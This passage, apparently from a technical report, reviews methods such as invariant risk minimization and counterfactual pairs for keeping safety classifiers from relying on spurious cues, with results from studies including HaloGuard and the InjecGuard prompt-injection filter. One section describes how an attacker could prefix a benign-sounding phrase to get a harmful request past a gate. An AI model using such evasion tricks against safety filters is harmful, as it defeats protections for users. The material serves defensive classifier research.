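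The problem has two levels because checking the condition requires solving a separate minimization for every environment, and this has to happen for each candidate Φ. That is too slow for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty. Their first thought was to measure the distance between w and the best classifier for each environment, but this distance jumps abruptly near the solution they wanted. They measured the slope of the loss instead. They also noticed that w can be fixed in advance, since Φ can absorb any change to it. Their practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the final score and sets w to the number 1:

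minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether multiplying all the scores by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the loss in environment e. If it would, the classifier is too cautious or too confident there. The factor λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the ordinary loss, so IRMv1 with λ = 0 is ordinary training.

For a gate that uses only sentence form with weight β, the derivative works out to β · (q − pₑ), where q is the probability the gate assigns to its verdict and pₑ is how often form agrees with the label in environment e. With the pooled weight this gives

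- source A: 1.39 · (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.139
- source B: 1.39 · (0.8 − 0.7) = +0.139

Each source adds 0.019 · λ to the objective. For the gate that uses only intent, both derivatives are zero.

Training yields a gate that ignores form only if λ is large. For the gate that uses both features, the squared derivative is just 0.0043 in each source, while giving up form raises log loss by 0.13. The gate that uses only intent therefore has the lower total once λ exceeds about 30.

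Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on colored images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels flipped. Color agreed with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% of a classifier trained on gray images. The comparison favors IRMv1 because the researchers selected its settings partly by test accuracy and chose those for ordinary training arbitrarily. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) criticizes this and points out that nobody has a principled way to choose λ.

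### Injected shortcuts in text

The most detailed test on text comes from Grunenwald and colleagues. They created shortcuts by each of the three mechanisms from the first section (label-generated features, confounding and selection) in each of three data sets:

- 100,000 book reviews from Amazon, labeled helpful or unhelpful
- 127,600 news articles in four topics (AG News)
- 87,533 film plot descriptions, labeled thriller or romance (IMDB)

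For label-generated shortcuts, a program inserted a class-related word such as "moon" or "sun" before every common function word. The word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. For confounding, a hidden variable influenced the label, and the inserted word copied that variable with an error rate of 1% or 10%. For selection, the researchers only chose which texts to keep. In the film data, for instance, 70% or 90% of the texts were long romances or short thrillers. The test data completely reversed each shortcut.

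DistilBERT, a small language model, converted each text to 768 numbers. Its parameters stayed frozen, and both methods trained only a single linear layer on top, so they had the same features available and differed only in the training objective. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy IRM lost on data like the training set.

| Shortcut and data | ERM, shortcut reversed | IRM, shortcut reversed | Loss on familiar data |
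|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated, Amazon | 11.7% | 67.2% | 5.6 points |
| Label-generated, AG News | 41.7% | 79.8% | 4.1 |
| Label-generated, IMDB | 14.7% | 72.8% | 2.2 |
| Confounding, Amazon | 50.1% | 63.8% | 3.6 |
| Confounding, AG News | 24.4% | 69.9% | 11.7 |
| Confounding, IMDB | 62.2% | 69.1% | 2.2 |
| Selection, Amazon | 54.4% | 72.1% | 5.5 |
| Selection, AG News | 75.6% | 83.6% | 4.5 |
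| Selection, IMDB | 20.9% | 70.1% | 7.8 |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points when the shortcut reversed and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points when it didn't. A complete reversal is an extreme case, and an operator is more likely to see a mixture. If some inputs resemble the training data and the rest have the shortcut reversed, IRM performs better overall once the reversed share exceeds a threshold, which ranges from about 4% (label-generated, IMDB) to 36% (selection, AG News).

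IRM's benefit also depends on how much the environments differ. Grunenwald and colleagues held the average strength of the shortcut constant and varied the gap between the two environments. With no gap, IRM has no difference between environments to learn from and performs the same as ERM. A small gap was often enough for an improvement, and accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, had found the same tendency on the colored digits.

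Two of the researchers' choices are reasons to discount these gains somewhat. They chose λ = 100 after comparing four values by their accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed, which a developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't do. They also flipped 20% of the training labels in the label-generated experiments so that the real signal wouldn't dominate, and this favors IRM. In their search for λ on the news articles, IRM at λ = 100 was less accurate than ERM with clean labels, at 73% versus 81%. With a quarter of the labels flipped, IRM's accuracy rose to 81% and ERM's fell to 31%.

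The confounding results look the least reliable. In the same search, which averaged over two strengths of the correlation, ERM beat IRM in all 12 confounding settings, by 0.9 to 3.3 points even at the best λ. This is inconsistent with Grunenwald and colleagues' claim that every version of IRM consistently did better. The averaging may explain the difference from the main experiment, since a weak shortcut hurts ERM less, but they don't discuss it.

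### Gender and actor names

A person's gender is harder to separate from the content of a text than an inserted word like "moon", because names, pronouns and many other words reveal it. Grunenwald and colleagues used about 397,000 short biographies and trained classifiers to distinguish one mostly male profession from one mostly female profession. They sampled the biographies so that the person's gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of the biographies in one environment and 80% in the other, and they flipped a quarter of the labels. Every test biography described someone of the minority gender in their profession.

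Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five closest pairs and from 58.4% to 85.3% for the five most distant. This is probably because biographies of rappers and nurses differ in so many ways that a classifier can tell them apart with little reliance on gender, while biographies of attorneys and paralegals share most of their vocabulary. IRM raised accuracy on attorneys and paralegals from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance. This suggests that shortcuts reduce a gate's accuracy most near the boundary of the policy, where harmful and safe requests are about the same topics.

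A second experiment used actors' names as a cue that carries its own meaning. The researchers put the names into 5% of film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. The name matched the label every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The researchers then tested the classifiers on the original reviews and on versions with a matching or misleading name.

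| Method | Original | Matching name | Misleading name | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% | 73.9% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% | 70.4% |

With λ = 100, names had much less influence, but the classifier performed worse on reviews without an added name. A weaker penalty of λ = 10 gave the best average, 74.5%, but did little to reduce reliance on the shortcut. A misleading name still lowered performance by an average of 14.6 points, compared with 18.6 for ERM.

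Even the result for λ = 100 looks better than it is. A misleading name lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on average, but that average combines a 14.8-point drop on negative reviews with Freeman's name and a 5.1-point gain on positive reviews with Sandler's. Someone testing a gate this way should therefore report accuracy on harmful and safe texts separately.

### An early test on toxic comments

An older paper, *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), describes the application closest to a safety gate. Adragna, Madras and colleagues applied IRM to toxicity classification on CivilComments to stop a classifier from treating the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. For each of four groups, they built two training environments and a test environment. In each environment, half the comments were toxic and half mentioned the group. Mention and toxicity agreed in 80% of comments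 in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. A logistic regression classified the comments using embeddings from a language model.

| Group mentioned | ERM, familiar data | IRM, familiar data | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
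| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM helped for three of the four groups, by 5 to 10 points. It also reduced the unfairness that motivated the study. The gap in error rates between comments that mention Black people and comments that don't, averaged over the two kinds of error, fell from 50 to 30 points. But the gains were modest. A logistic regression trained on comments that mention no group at all reached 80.3%, which Adragna and colleagues take as a rough ceiling for a classifier that ignores the groups. IRM scored about 20 points lower, even though they too had tuned both methods partly on the reversed data.

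To check that IRM had weakened the classifier's reliance on group mentions, they added an explicit yes-or-no indicator for the mention to the input. ERM's accuracy on the reversed data then fell by another 8 to 16 points, and IRM's by 2 to 6. IRM reduced the classifier's dependence on the cue but didn't eliminate it.

Adragna and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied on comment length instead. To test this, they repeated the experiment with two simpler ways of representing a comment, the sum of its word vectors and their average. The two point in the same direction, but the sum grows with the number of words. With sums, IRM reached 62.3% on the reversed data. With averages, it reached exactly 50%, even on familiar data, and ERM fell to 12%. They conclude that length was probably the stable feature. If so, IRM found a feature that is stable but doesn't make a comment toxic, and a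 classifier that relies on it would fail on a platform that limits comment length.

The experiment doesn't quite establish this. Averaging also makes the numbers much smaller, and the training discouraged large weights, so the classifier may have relied on the yes-or-no indicator because the word values had become too small to use. An average of word vectors should still contain some trace of an insult. Rescaling the averages to the size of the sums would have distinguished between the two explanations.

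### Reasons to doubt the method

Two theoretical papers explain how IRM can fail even with unlimited data. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data in which some features have a stable relation to the label and others have one that varies across environments. It proves that if the features mix linearly and the classifier is linear, IRM finds the right solution only when there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, some combination of the varying features looks stable, and using it lowers the loss.

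For example, suppose form agrees with the label for 90% of prompts in source A and 70% in source B, length agrees for 70% in A and 90% in B, and the two cues are independent given the label. In either source, the odds of harm are 21 to 1 for prompts with both harmful cues (0.9 · 0.7 against 0.1 · 0.3) and even for prompts with exactly one, taken together. A gate that counts the cues is therefore equally well calibrated in both sources, so IRM's criterion doesn't rule it out. A third source in which both cues agree with the label 90% of the time would break this equal calibration, because the odds for prompts with both cues would be 81 to 1 there.

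Grunenwald and colleagues obtained their positive results while introducing one shortcut at a time, for which two environments can be enough. The audit of the toxicity classifiers found ten cues in use, some of them closely related. Removing all ten would require up to eleven suitable environments.

For the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only the stable features on inputs resembling the training data and all features, as ERM would, on other inputs. Its penalty is almost zero because training measures the penalty only on the training data. Its accuracy is close to zero when the test data differ enough from the training data and the varying cues' correlation with the label reverses. The proof shows that such a classifier exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. A single linear layer on a frozen model has little capacity to represent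 such a classifier, but developers usually make a gate by fine-tuning a whole language model, which has ample capacity.

The penalty can also fail with large models, because it responds to miscalibration on the training data, which a large model can fit almost perfectly. If a gate gives every training prompt a 99.9% probability for its correct label, the derivative is about 6.9 · 0.001 = 0.007 in size and its square is about 0.00005. The square is this small whichever features the gate used, so the penalty no longer favors the stable ones.

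Kamath and colleagues found a weakness in IRMv1. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the scores together would help, so excess confidence on some prompts can offset excess caution on others. In their example, which uses squared error for training, a stable feature is wrong 10% of the time, and a shortcut is wrong 20% of the time in one environment and 25% in the other. The table shows the probability of harm when the stable feature indicates harm, in terms of a gate.

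| Method | Shortcut also indicates harm | Shortcut indicates safety |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97% | 72% |
| The full two-level objective | 90% | 90% |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 98% | 65% |

IRMv1 ends up relying on the shortcut more than ordinary training does. All three give the same verdicts at a threshold of 50%, but the difference would affect a gate that blocks only at high probabilities. Adding more sources doesn't help unless the shortcut is wrong at least 29% of the time on average. With squared error, the failure arises only when the stable feature is wrong less than 14.64% of the time, so it affects an estimate of intent that is 90% accurate but not one that is 80% accurate. With log loss, which is usual for classifiers, the stable feature has to be even more accurate for the failure to arise, and Kamath and colleagues give an example in which it is wrong 5% of the time.

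It is less clear how much this matters in practice. When they trained neural networks on colored digits with the same error rates, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM, although the theory predicts it should do worse. They did confirm that IRMv1 lost the clear advantage it had in the original experiment.

### Results with ready-made environments

Broad comparisons on realistic data have also been disappointing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, compared many methods for handling new environments in DomainBed, a 2021 benchmark of image classifiers. According to Kamath and colleagues, ordinary training with current models and data augmentation did as well as the best of these methods. IRM also showed no consistent advantage on WILDS, a collection of naturally occurring shifts that includes text, according to Grunenwald and colleagues.

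The usual reply is that the environments in such comparisons come with the data, so the shortcut may not vary between them. *IRM—when It Works and When It Doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) provides evidence for this from natural language inference. As Grunenwald and colleagues describe the results, IRM was of limited use when the environments were the genres of the MNLI data, such as fiction and telephone conversations. It did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. A possible explanation is that the writers' habits, such as using negation in contradictions, were the same in every genre, so splitting the data by genre left the shortcut about equally strong in each environment.

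The reply defends IRM but weakens the reason to use it. A developer who knows the bias well enough to build environments around it could also balance the data by that bias directly, as in the previous section, without having to choose λ. IRM is most attractive when the developer knows the data sources but not the spurious cues, and the cues happen to vary across those sources. The natural comparisons suggest that developers can't count on this variation.

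### Choosing environments for a safety gate

No study described here has applied IRM to a guard model, so advice on choosing environments must come from the theory and from experiments on other classifiers. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a data set at random is useless, because both halves have the same shortcuts at the same strength. They also warn that splitting it by an arbitrary variable can be harmful, because the relation between the relevant features and the label may also change. For this reason, it would be a bad choice to split the data by an earlier gate's verdict.

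Generators are probably the most promising way to define environments. Developers often use several language models to write prompts, and each has its own habits of phrasing. Developers can increase this variation by instructing one model to write most of its harmful prompts as questions. For gates that classify responses, each environment can contain the responses written by one model.

Data sets from different suppliers vary in more respects, but many contain only harmful or only safe prompts. Such a set can't be an environment, because the best classifier for it gives every prompt the same label. Even when sources contain both labels, the share of harmful prompts should be the same in each. Suppose the estimate of intent is right for 80% of harmful and 80% of safe prompts everywhere. When the estimate indicates harm, the probability of harm is 80% in a source where half the prompts are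 harmful, but only 31% in a source where a tenth are. The best score then differs between sources even though the feature is stable, and IRM penalizes the feature. Grunenwald and colleagues discuss this problem for data in which the label generates the text, as in much gate data. They kept the class shares constant to avoid it, which a developer can also do by sampling.

Using different languages as training environments helps with some spurious cues but not others. English trigger words vary between an English and a Chinese data set, and punctuation may too. But if the developer translated the same prompts, commands remain commands, so sentence form predicts the label equally well in every language.

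Time periods are useful environments because users and attackers change how they write, but the labels have to follow one policy throughout. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 change to its biology rules allowed many queries that were previously blocked. If a developer used labels from before and after such a change as two environments, IRM would discourage the gate from using the content of those queries, because its relationship to the labels would differ between the two. The developer would first have to relabel the older data under the new policy.

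Before training, it helps to measure how strongly the cues found in an audit correlate with the label in each candidate source, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the gap between sources. For a gate that uses only form, sources where form matches the label 82% and 78% of the time produce a penalty 25 times smaller than sources at 90% and 70%. Raising λ to compensate also amplifies chance differences. With 500 prompts per source, an 80% feature will typically differ by two or three points between sources by chance, so IRM can't distinguish a cue with a gap that small from a stable feature. Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates in a three-environment example by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might. When they enforced the condition behind IRMv1 exactly, the only classifier that satisfied it gave every input the same score.

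Invariant risk minimization can't remove a cue that is equally strong in every source. If form agreed with the label for 80% of prompts in both A and B, its best weight would be 1.39 in each, the same as for the estimate of intent. Both features would have a penalty of zero, so no value of λ could favor one over the other. Comment length may have been such a cue in the toxicity study. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *CADET* about self-driving cars, where a planner may learn to slow down near a certain building because drivers in the training data did. If drivers slowed down there in every environment, comparing environments can't reveal that the building is irrelevant. They therefore use outside knowledge about which objects could physically affect the car's path. For a gate, the outside knowledge is the policy and a person's judgment that a question can be as dangerous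 as a command. A developer can use that judgment to commission harmful questions and safe commands, but only after somebody suspects that the classifier is relying on form.

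## Training on counterfactual pairs

Adjustment and invariant risk minimization use only the examples a developer already has. If those contain no harmful questions, someone has to write some. A systematic way to do this is with counterfactual pairs, in which two texts differ in one chosen property and are otherwise as similar as possible. Auditors use such pairs to test a finished classifier. Adding them to the training data is called counterfactual data augmentation.

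### Two kinds of pair

The first kind of pair changes whether the request is harmful but keeps its surface features, so the label flips. For example, "Explain how to open a stranger's locked car without anyone noticing" becomes "Explain how to open my own locked car without anyone noticing". Both are imperatives of about the same length and share most of their words, so a classifier has to learn from the part that changed to tell them apart.

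In the second kind of pair, the wording changes but the request remains equally harmful, so the label stays the same. For example, "How does one open a stranger's locked car without anyone noticing?" is as harmful as the same request phrased as a command. Training on both versions teaches the classifier to ignore sentence form.

Surface edits remove only the cues a developer has thought of. Edits that change whether the text is harmful can also weaken cues nobody has listed, because those cues stay in the text and appear under both labels. These edits are harder to write, since the writer has to know what makes the text harmful under the policy and may have to turn harmless prompts into dangerous ones.

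### Rewriting film reviews

The method goes back to Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). Earlier researchers had swapped gendered words automatically. Kaushik and colleagues instead paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative, keeping the text coherent and making only necessary changes. They obtained 2,440 pairs and trained on 1,707 of them. The table shows the accuracy of a small recurrent network.

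| Trained on | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

Training on the revised texts alone also fails, because it reverses the shortcut. In the running example, suppose a writer makes every harmful prompt safe and every safe prompt harmful without changing its form. The 1,000 revised prompts then include 400 safe imperatives and 100 harmful ones, so imperatives now predict safety. When the developer combines the original and revised sets, the correlations cancel. In the reviews, genre stopped predicting sentiment once the training data included both versions.

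The table probably overstates how much a modern safety classifier would gain from counterfactual pairs. The combined set is twice as large as the original, which helps by itself, and Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT lost less accuracy on the revised reviews than the small network did. However, BERT's accuracy on natural language inference fell by more than 30 points when workers had rewritten the premises.

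The 89.1% is also suspiciously high, because the revised reviews were easier to classify than the originals. The workers may have repeated the same few kinds of edit, such as changing "3 stars" to "8 stars", and repeated edits can add new spurious patterns to the pairs.

### Twins on one side or both

A developer of a safety gate can write a safe twin for each harmful prompt. In the running example, this adds 400 safe imperatives and 100 safe questions if the twins keep the form of the originals. The developer can also write a harmful twin for each safe prompt.

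| Training data | Imperatives, harmful / safe | Questions, harmful / safe | Harmful share of imperatives | Harmful share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 / 100 | 100 / 400 | 80% | 20% |
| With safe twins | 400 / 500 | 100 / 500 | 44% | 17% |
| With twins on both sides | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 50% | 50% |

Safe twins reduce the odds ratio between form and harm from 16 to 4, but questions are still more likely than imperatives to be safe. When trained on the original data, the gate whose estimate of intent is right for 75% of prompts blocked every imperative and passed every question. With safe twins in the training data, it blocks an imperative only if the estimated intent is harmful, so it wrongly blocks 25% of safe imperatives instead of all of them. It still passes every harmful question. With both safe and harmful twins, it follows its estimate of intent for imperatives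 and questions, as it does after weighting.

Part of this comes from class imbalance, since adding safe twins reduces the share of harmful prompts to a third. Giving harmful prompts double weight would correct that, and the gate would then follow intent at a threshold of 50%. But among prompts with harmful estimated intent, imperatives would score 83% and questions 55%, so any threshold between 55% and 83% would let all the harmful questions through.

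The general rule is simple. Suppose a cue occurs in h harmful prompts and s safe ones, and every twin keeps it. The harmful share of prompts with the cue is then

- with safe twins only: h / (2h + s)
- with twins on both sides: (h + s) / (2h + 2s) = 1/2

The first expression is at most one half, no matter how strongly the cue was originally correlated with harm, but it can still be zero. Safe twins therefore work well against words that make harmless text look dangerous, but poorly against words that make dangerous text look harmless.

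Suppose 100 safe training prompts begin with "For a workplace safety course" and no harmful prompt does. Adding safe twins of the harmful prompts won't change this, because those twins won't contain the phrase either. The classifier can then treat the phrase as proof of safety, and an attacker can get a harmful request past it by putting the phrase in front. If each of the 100 safe prompts also had a harmful twin that kept the phrase, only half of the prompts containing it would be safe.

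Developers can put the phrase in front of harmful prompts they already have and keep the label, which takes less work than writing new harmful requests. This protects only against phrases someone has thought of, and someone has to check that the requests are still harmful with the phrase added.

### Writing and checking pairs

A writer needs to know which property to change, which label the new text should have, and that everything else should stay the same. Someone who doesn't know the intended label should then label the result. For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers check each pair and discarded about 9% of the data. For film reviews, they checked the revisions themselves and rejected about 2%. Revising a review took a worker roughly five minutes, and the whole study cost $10,778.

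Each pair needs a check of its form as well as its labels. The short programs from an audit can confirm that a changed prompt has kept its sentence form and approximate length, or that a rewrite meant to alter only the form has changed it. If either half of a pair fails, it is best to discard both, because keeping one creates a new imbalance. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports such an imbalance in translation, where language models refused to translate 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in a typical language, which left too many safe ones.

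An automatic checker can also reject good data. In a pilot with 30 harmful prompts translated into Amharic, the HaloGuard checker rejected 29 translations that a manual review found accurate. The developers turned the checker off for Amharic and two other languages.

Both prompts in a pair, and everything derived from them, should go in the same data split. If the harmful prompt is in the training set and its safe twin is in the test set, the classifier may mislabel the twin because it recognizes the topic, or a good score may reflect familiarity with the topic. HaloGuard's developers therefore keep each prompt in the same split as its twin, its disguised versions and all their translations.

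*SAFETYPAIRS* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) used an image-editing model to remove whatever made a picture unsafe, such as a weapon. GPT-4o then checked the edits by answering about five yes-or-no questions on what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest by hand. About one edit in five survived, which left 1,510 pairs.

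Eight vision-language models were between 0.2 and 5 points less accurate on these images than on the ordinary images in the source data set. Their most common error was to label both images in a pair safe. Part of the difference comes from which images passed the checks. GPT-4o caught 46% of the unsafe images in the source data and 39% of those in the pairs, even though the unsafe image in each pair is an unedited original.

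Helbling and colleagues also trained small classifiers on 2 to 32 images per class, and adding the edited safe images improved results on images held out from the source data. They reported these gains only as curves. They edited unsafe images into safe ones and never the reverse, which they found produced more realistic pictures. Every edited training image is therefore safe, so a classifier could learn to treat traces of editing as a sign of safety. This can't explain the gains, because the test images had no such traces, but a classifier that learned this shortcut could be fooled by someone who edits harmful pictures.

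### Relevant features that the pairs leave out

Any feature that the edit leaves unchanged in a counterfactual pair becomes equally common in harmful and safe text. This discourages the classifier from relying on unlisted shortcuts, but can also discourage it from relying on features that are relevant to harm.

In the locked car example, the stranger's ownership of the car and the request for secrecy both suggest theft. If writers always make the prompt safe by changing the owner, "without anyone noticing" appears equally often under both labels, and the classifier learns that the phrase is uninformative. It may then label "Explain how to open a locked car without anyone noticing" as safe, because the prompt doesn't mention an owner and secrecy is the only warning sign. This can happen even when every training label is correct, if the pairs cover too few of the ways a request can be harmful.

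Counterfactual pairs help a classifier learn the relevant features that writers change, but can keep it from learning the relevant features they leave unchanged. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2022) identified this as a reason the method can fail.

Kaushik and colleagues' data suggest that there are many ways to reverse a review's sentiment and that any one revision uses only some of them. When two workers revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16% in the longest reviews. The final data set nevertheless kept only one revision per review. A developer could keep several, or ask different writers to change different things.

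Another response is to allow larger edits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. They had a language model write looser variants that stay similar to the original review but vary more in wording. Training on these variants improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of data, and in some settings worked better than training on pairs written by people. However, looser edits also change more of the surface, so the two texts in a pair may differ in length, tone and sentence form, and the classifier can use those differences.

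### Safe twins across a whole policy

HaloGuard 1.0, released in July 2026, is the largest use of counterfactual pairs in a safety classifier described here. Its written policy has 2,940 subcategories in 46 parts, of which 29 describe harmful topics and 17 describe ordinary harmless ones. For each harmful subcategory, the policy lists the words it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate requests most easily confused with it. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the legitimate requests include help analyzing a fire investigation report.

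A language model writes a harmful prompt and its safe twin in a single call, imitating the style of a real prompt. The twin keeps the topic and as much of the alarming vocabulary as possible but has one of nine kinds of legitimate purpose, such as legal, historical, journalistic or forensic. The developers count 155,769 safe twins in the pool from which they drew the training data. If each twin had its own harmful partner, the pool would contain 311,538 paired records, but only 231,231 are marked as belonging to a pair. Either many twins share a harmful partner or many of the links are missing.

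HaloGuard's smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven benchmarks of harmful and harmless prompts. It wrongly blocked 4.3% of the harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of the harmful ones. PolyGuard-Qwen, the best of the other open models, averaged an F1 of 87.0% with 7 billion parameters. For HaloGuard's larger model, with 4 billion parameters, the report gives two rates for wrongly blocked harmless prompts, 4.7% and 3.5%, and two for missed harmful prompts, 7.7% and 9.6%, so it is unclear which kind of error the extra size reduces.

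These are the developers' own measurements, and no experiment isolates the effect of the pairs. The recipe also includes a detailed policy, ordinary harmless prompts, disguised prompts, translations and several quality filters. To measure what the pairs add, the developers would have to replace the twins with an equal number of unpaired safe prompts and retrain the same model.

Familiarity with the benchmarks may explain some of the lead. The small model's widest margins over the best competitor were on ToxicChat (7.9 points) and WildGuard's test set (7.0 points), and the developers had used the training portions of both data sets as sources of style and difficult examples. Familiarity can't be the only explanation, though, because HaloGuard did worse than several competitors on the first version of Aegis, which also supplied training material.

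The developers argue that the true rate of missed harm is closer to 3.1%, because 77% of the apparent misses they reviewed were harmless under their policy. They may be right about cases like "Tell me a joke about men", which a benchmark had labeled harmful. But they reviewed only disagreements between the model and the benchmark. Errors that the two shared still count as correct, so the corrected rate could be too low.

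The design is also one-sided, because harmful subcategories get safe twins but safe ones don't get harmful twins. Since the safe twins have legal, historical or journalistic purposes, the classifier could learn to associate a mention of a statute or a newspaper with safety. The developers partly guard against this by applying the same disguises, such as educational pretexts and claims of authorization, to both harmful and safe prompts. This creates the second kind of pair, in which the surface changes but the label doesn't. However, they don't report how often such a pretext changes the verdict on a harmful prompt.

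Their multilingual results show that balancing a cue in the data doesn't always remove its effect. Translating safe twins along with the harmful prompts reduced the early design's bias against non-Latin scripts, but the small model still flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English in the same evaluation.

The cause of the difference is still unclear. Script alone doesn't explain it, because the rate for Chinese, Japanese and Korean was 22.5%. The developers blame a shortage of harmful examples in the two weak groups, but by their own count, harmful prompts make up a larger share of the Indic data (29%) and Southeast Asian data (30%) than of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data (25%).

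### Harmless sentences built from trigger words

Li and Liu ran the comparison that is missing for HaloGuard, though their method uses only the harmless half of each pair. They wanted to stop their prompt-injection filter, InjecGuard, from reacting to words such as "ignore". They first trained it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, then tested it on every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. No token is an attack by itself, so any token the filter flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing one to three of the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the filter from scratch with those sentences included.

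The table shows accuracy on NotInject's harmless sentences with trigger words, on other harmless texts, and on injections. The "extra formats" are 435 additional examples in formats such as emails and CSV files.

| Training data | NotInject | Other harmless texts | Injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| Basic data and new sentences | 89.4% | 84.7% | 71.6% |
| Basic data and extra formats | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
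| Basic data, extra formats and new sentences | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The new sentences raised accuracy on NotInject by 14 points with the basic data and 23 points with the extra formats, and the filter also caught slightly more injections. An existing method that discourages shortcuts through the training loss did almost as well on NotInject, at 86.7%, but reduced detection of injections from 76.0% to 65.5%. When Li and Liu continued training the existing filter instead of retraining from scratch, accuracy on NotInject reached just 68.1%.

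The gain on NotInject is probably somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training sentences and the test sentences from the same instructions. Accuracy on the other harmless texts, which don't have this problem, rose by 4 to 6 points.

Scanning single tokens can find only those that make harmless text look like an attack. It misses tokens that make an attack look harmless, because the classifier correctly labels them harmless on their own. The new sentences, which are all harmless, don't help with these tokens either. To find them, a developer could add each candidate token to known injections and see which ones lower the score.

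### Penalizing a change across a pair

So far the pairs have served as additional labeled examples. A developer can also penalize the classifier directly for treating the two halves of a pair differently:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · average of [ f(x) − f(x′) ]²

Here x and x′ differ only on the surface, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is Kumar and colleagues' penalty with the estimated effect of the cue set to zero. For the gate with the 90% estimate of intent, rewriting a harmful imperative as a question lowers the score from 97% to 69%, which adds about 0.08 · λ for that pair. The penalty must exclude pairs in which the harm changes, or it would train the gate to ignore harm.

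Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, found that adding such a penalty may not be enough. Their method compares the classifier's internal features, weighted by their influence on each class, instead of its final scores. Each training step first moves the features of the two halves of each pair closer together while keeping examples with different labels apart, then applies an ordinary training update. If the classifier still labels the two halves of too many pairs differently, the method shrinks the ordinary update to a fixed fraction of the first one so that it can't undo the correction.

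They tested it on three image tasks, including the colored digits from Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment. In Waterbirds-100, every water bird in training appears on water and every land bird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, which is correlated with gender. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-100 and CelebA, and average accuracy on the reversed test for the digits.

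| Data | Pairs | Ordinary training | Penalty simply added | Invariance Pair Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 1,208 | 16.1% | 10.2% | 72.8% |
| Waterbirds-100 | 124 | 37.9% | 33.1% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | 1,208 | 47.8% | 72.2% | 74.7% |

The Waterbirds result is impressive because each type of bird appears on only one background in the training data, so no weighting scheme could have worked. The pairs supply the missing combinations by pasting a bird onto the other background. Even 40 pairs gave 83.9%. But Surner and colleagues don't report results from adding the 124 pairs to the training data as labeled examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires the special update. On the digits, a method that recolors the training images did just as well, at 73.1%.

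CelebA is closer to text, because it is hard to change one property without affecting others. The image editor sometimes changed the hair along with the gender. On CelebA, the special update was only 2.5 points better than simply adding the penalty, and results varied by about 8 points between runs. Average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.8%. Just Train Twice, which needs no pairs, reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%.

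Surner and colleagues also measured the effect of poor pairs. On the colored digits, pairing each image with a recolored copy of itself gave 72.8%, pairing it with a similar image of the same digit gave 67.2%, and pairing it with a random image of the same digit gave 62.6%. Even imprecise pairs were much better than none, at least for a cue as simple as color.

*Models Know Their Shortcuts* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes Shortcut Guardrail, a method that needs neither hand-written pairs nor the original training data. It measures which tokens most influence the classifier's output and treats those as likely shortcuts. It then pairs each text with a copy that has a token hidden, and trains a small set of additional weights to keep the classifier's internal representations of the two similar.

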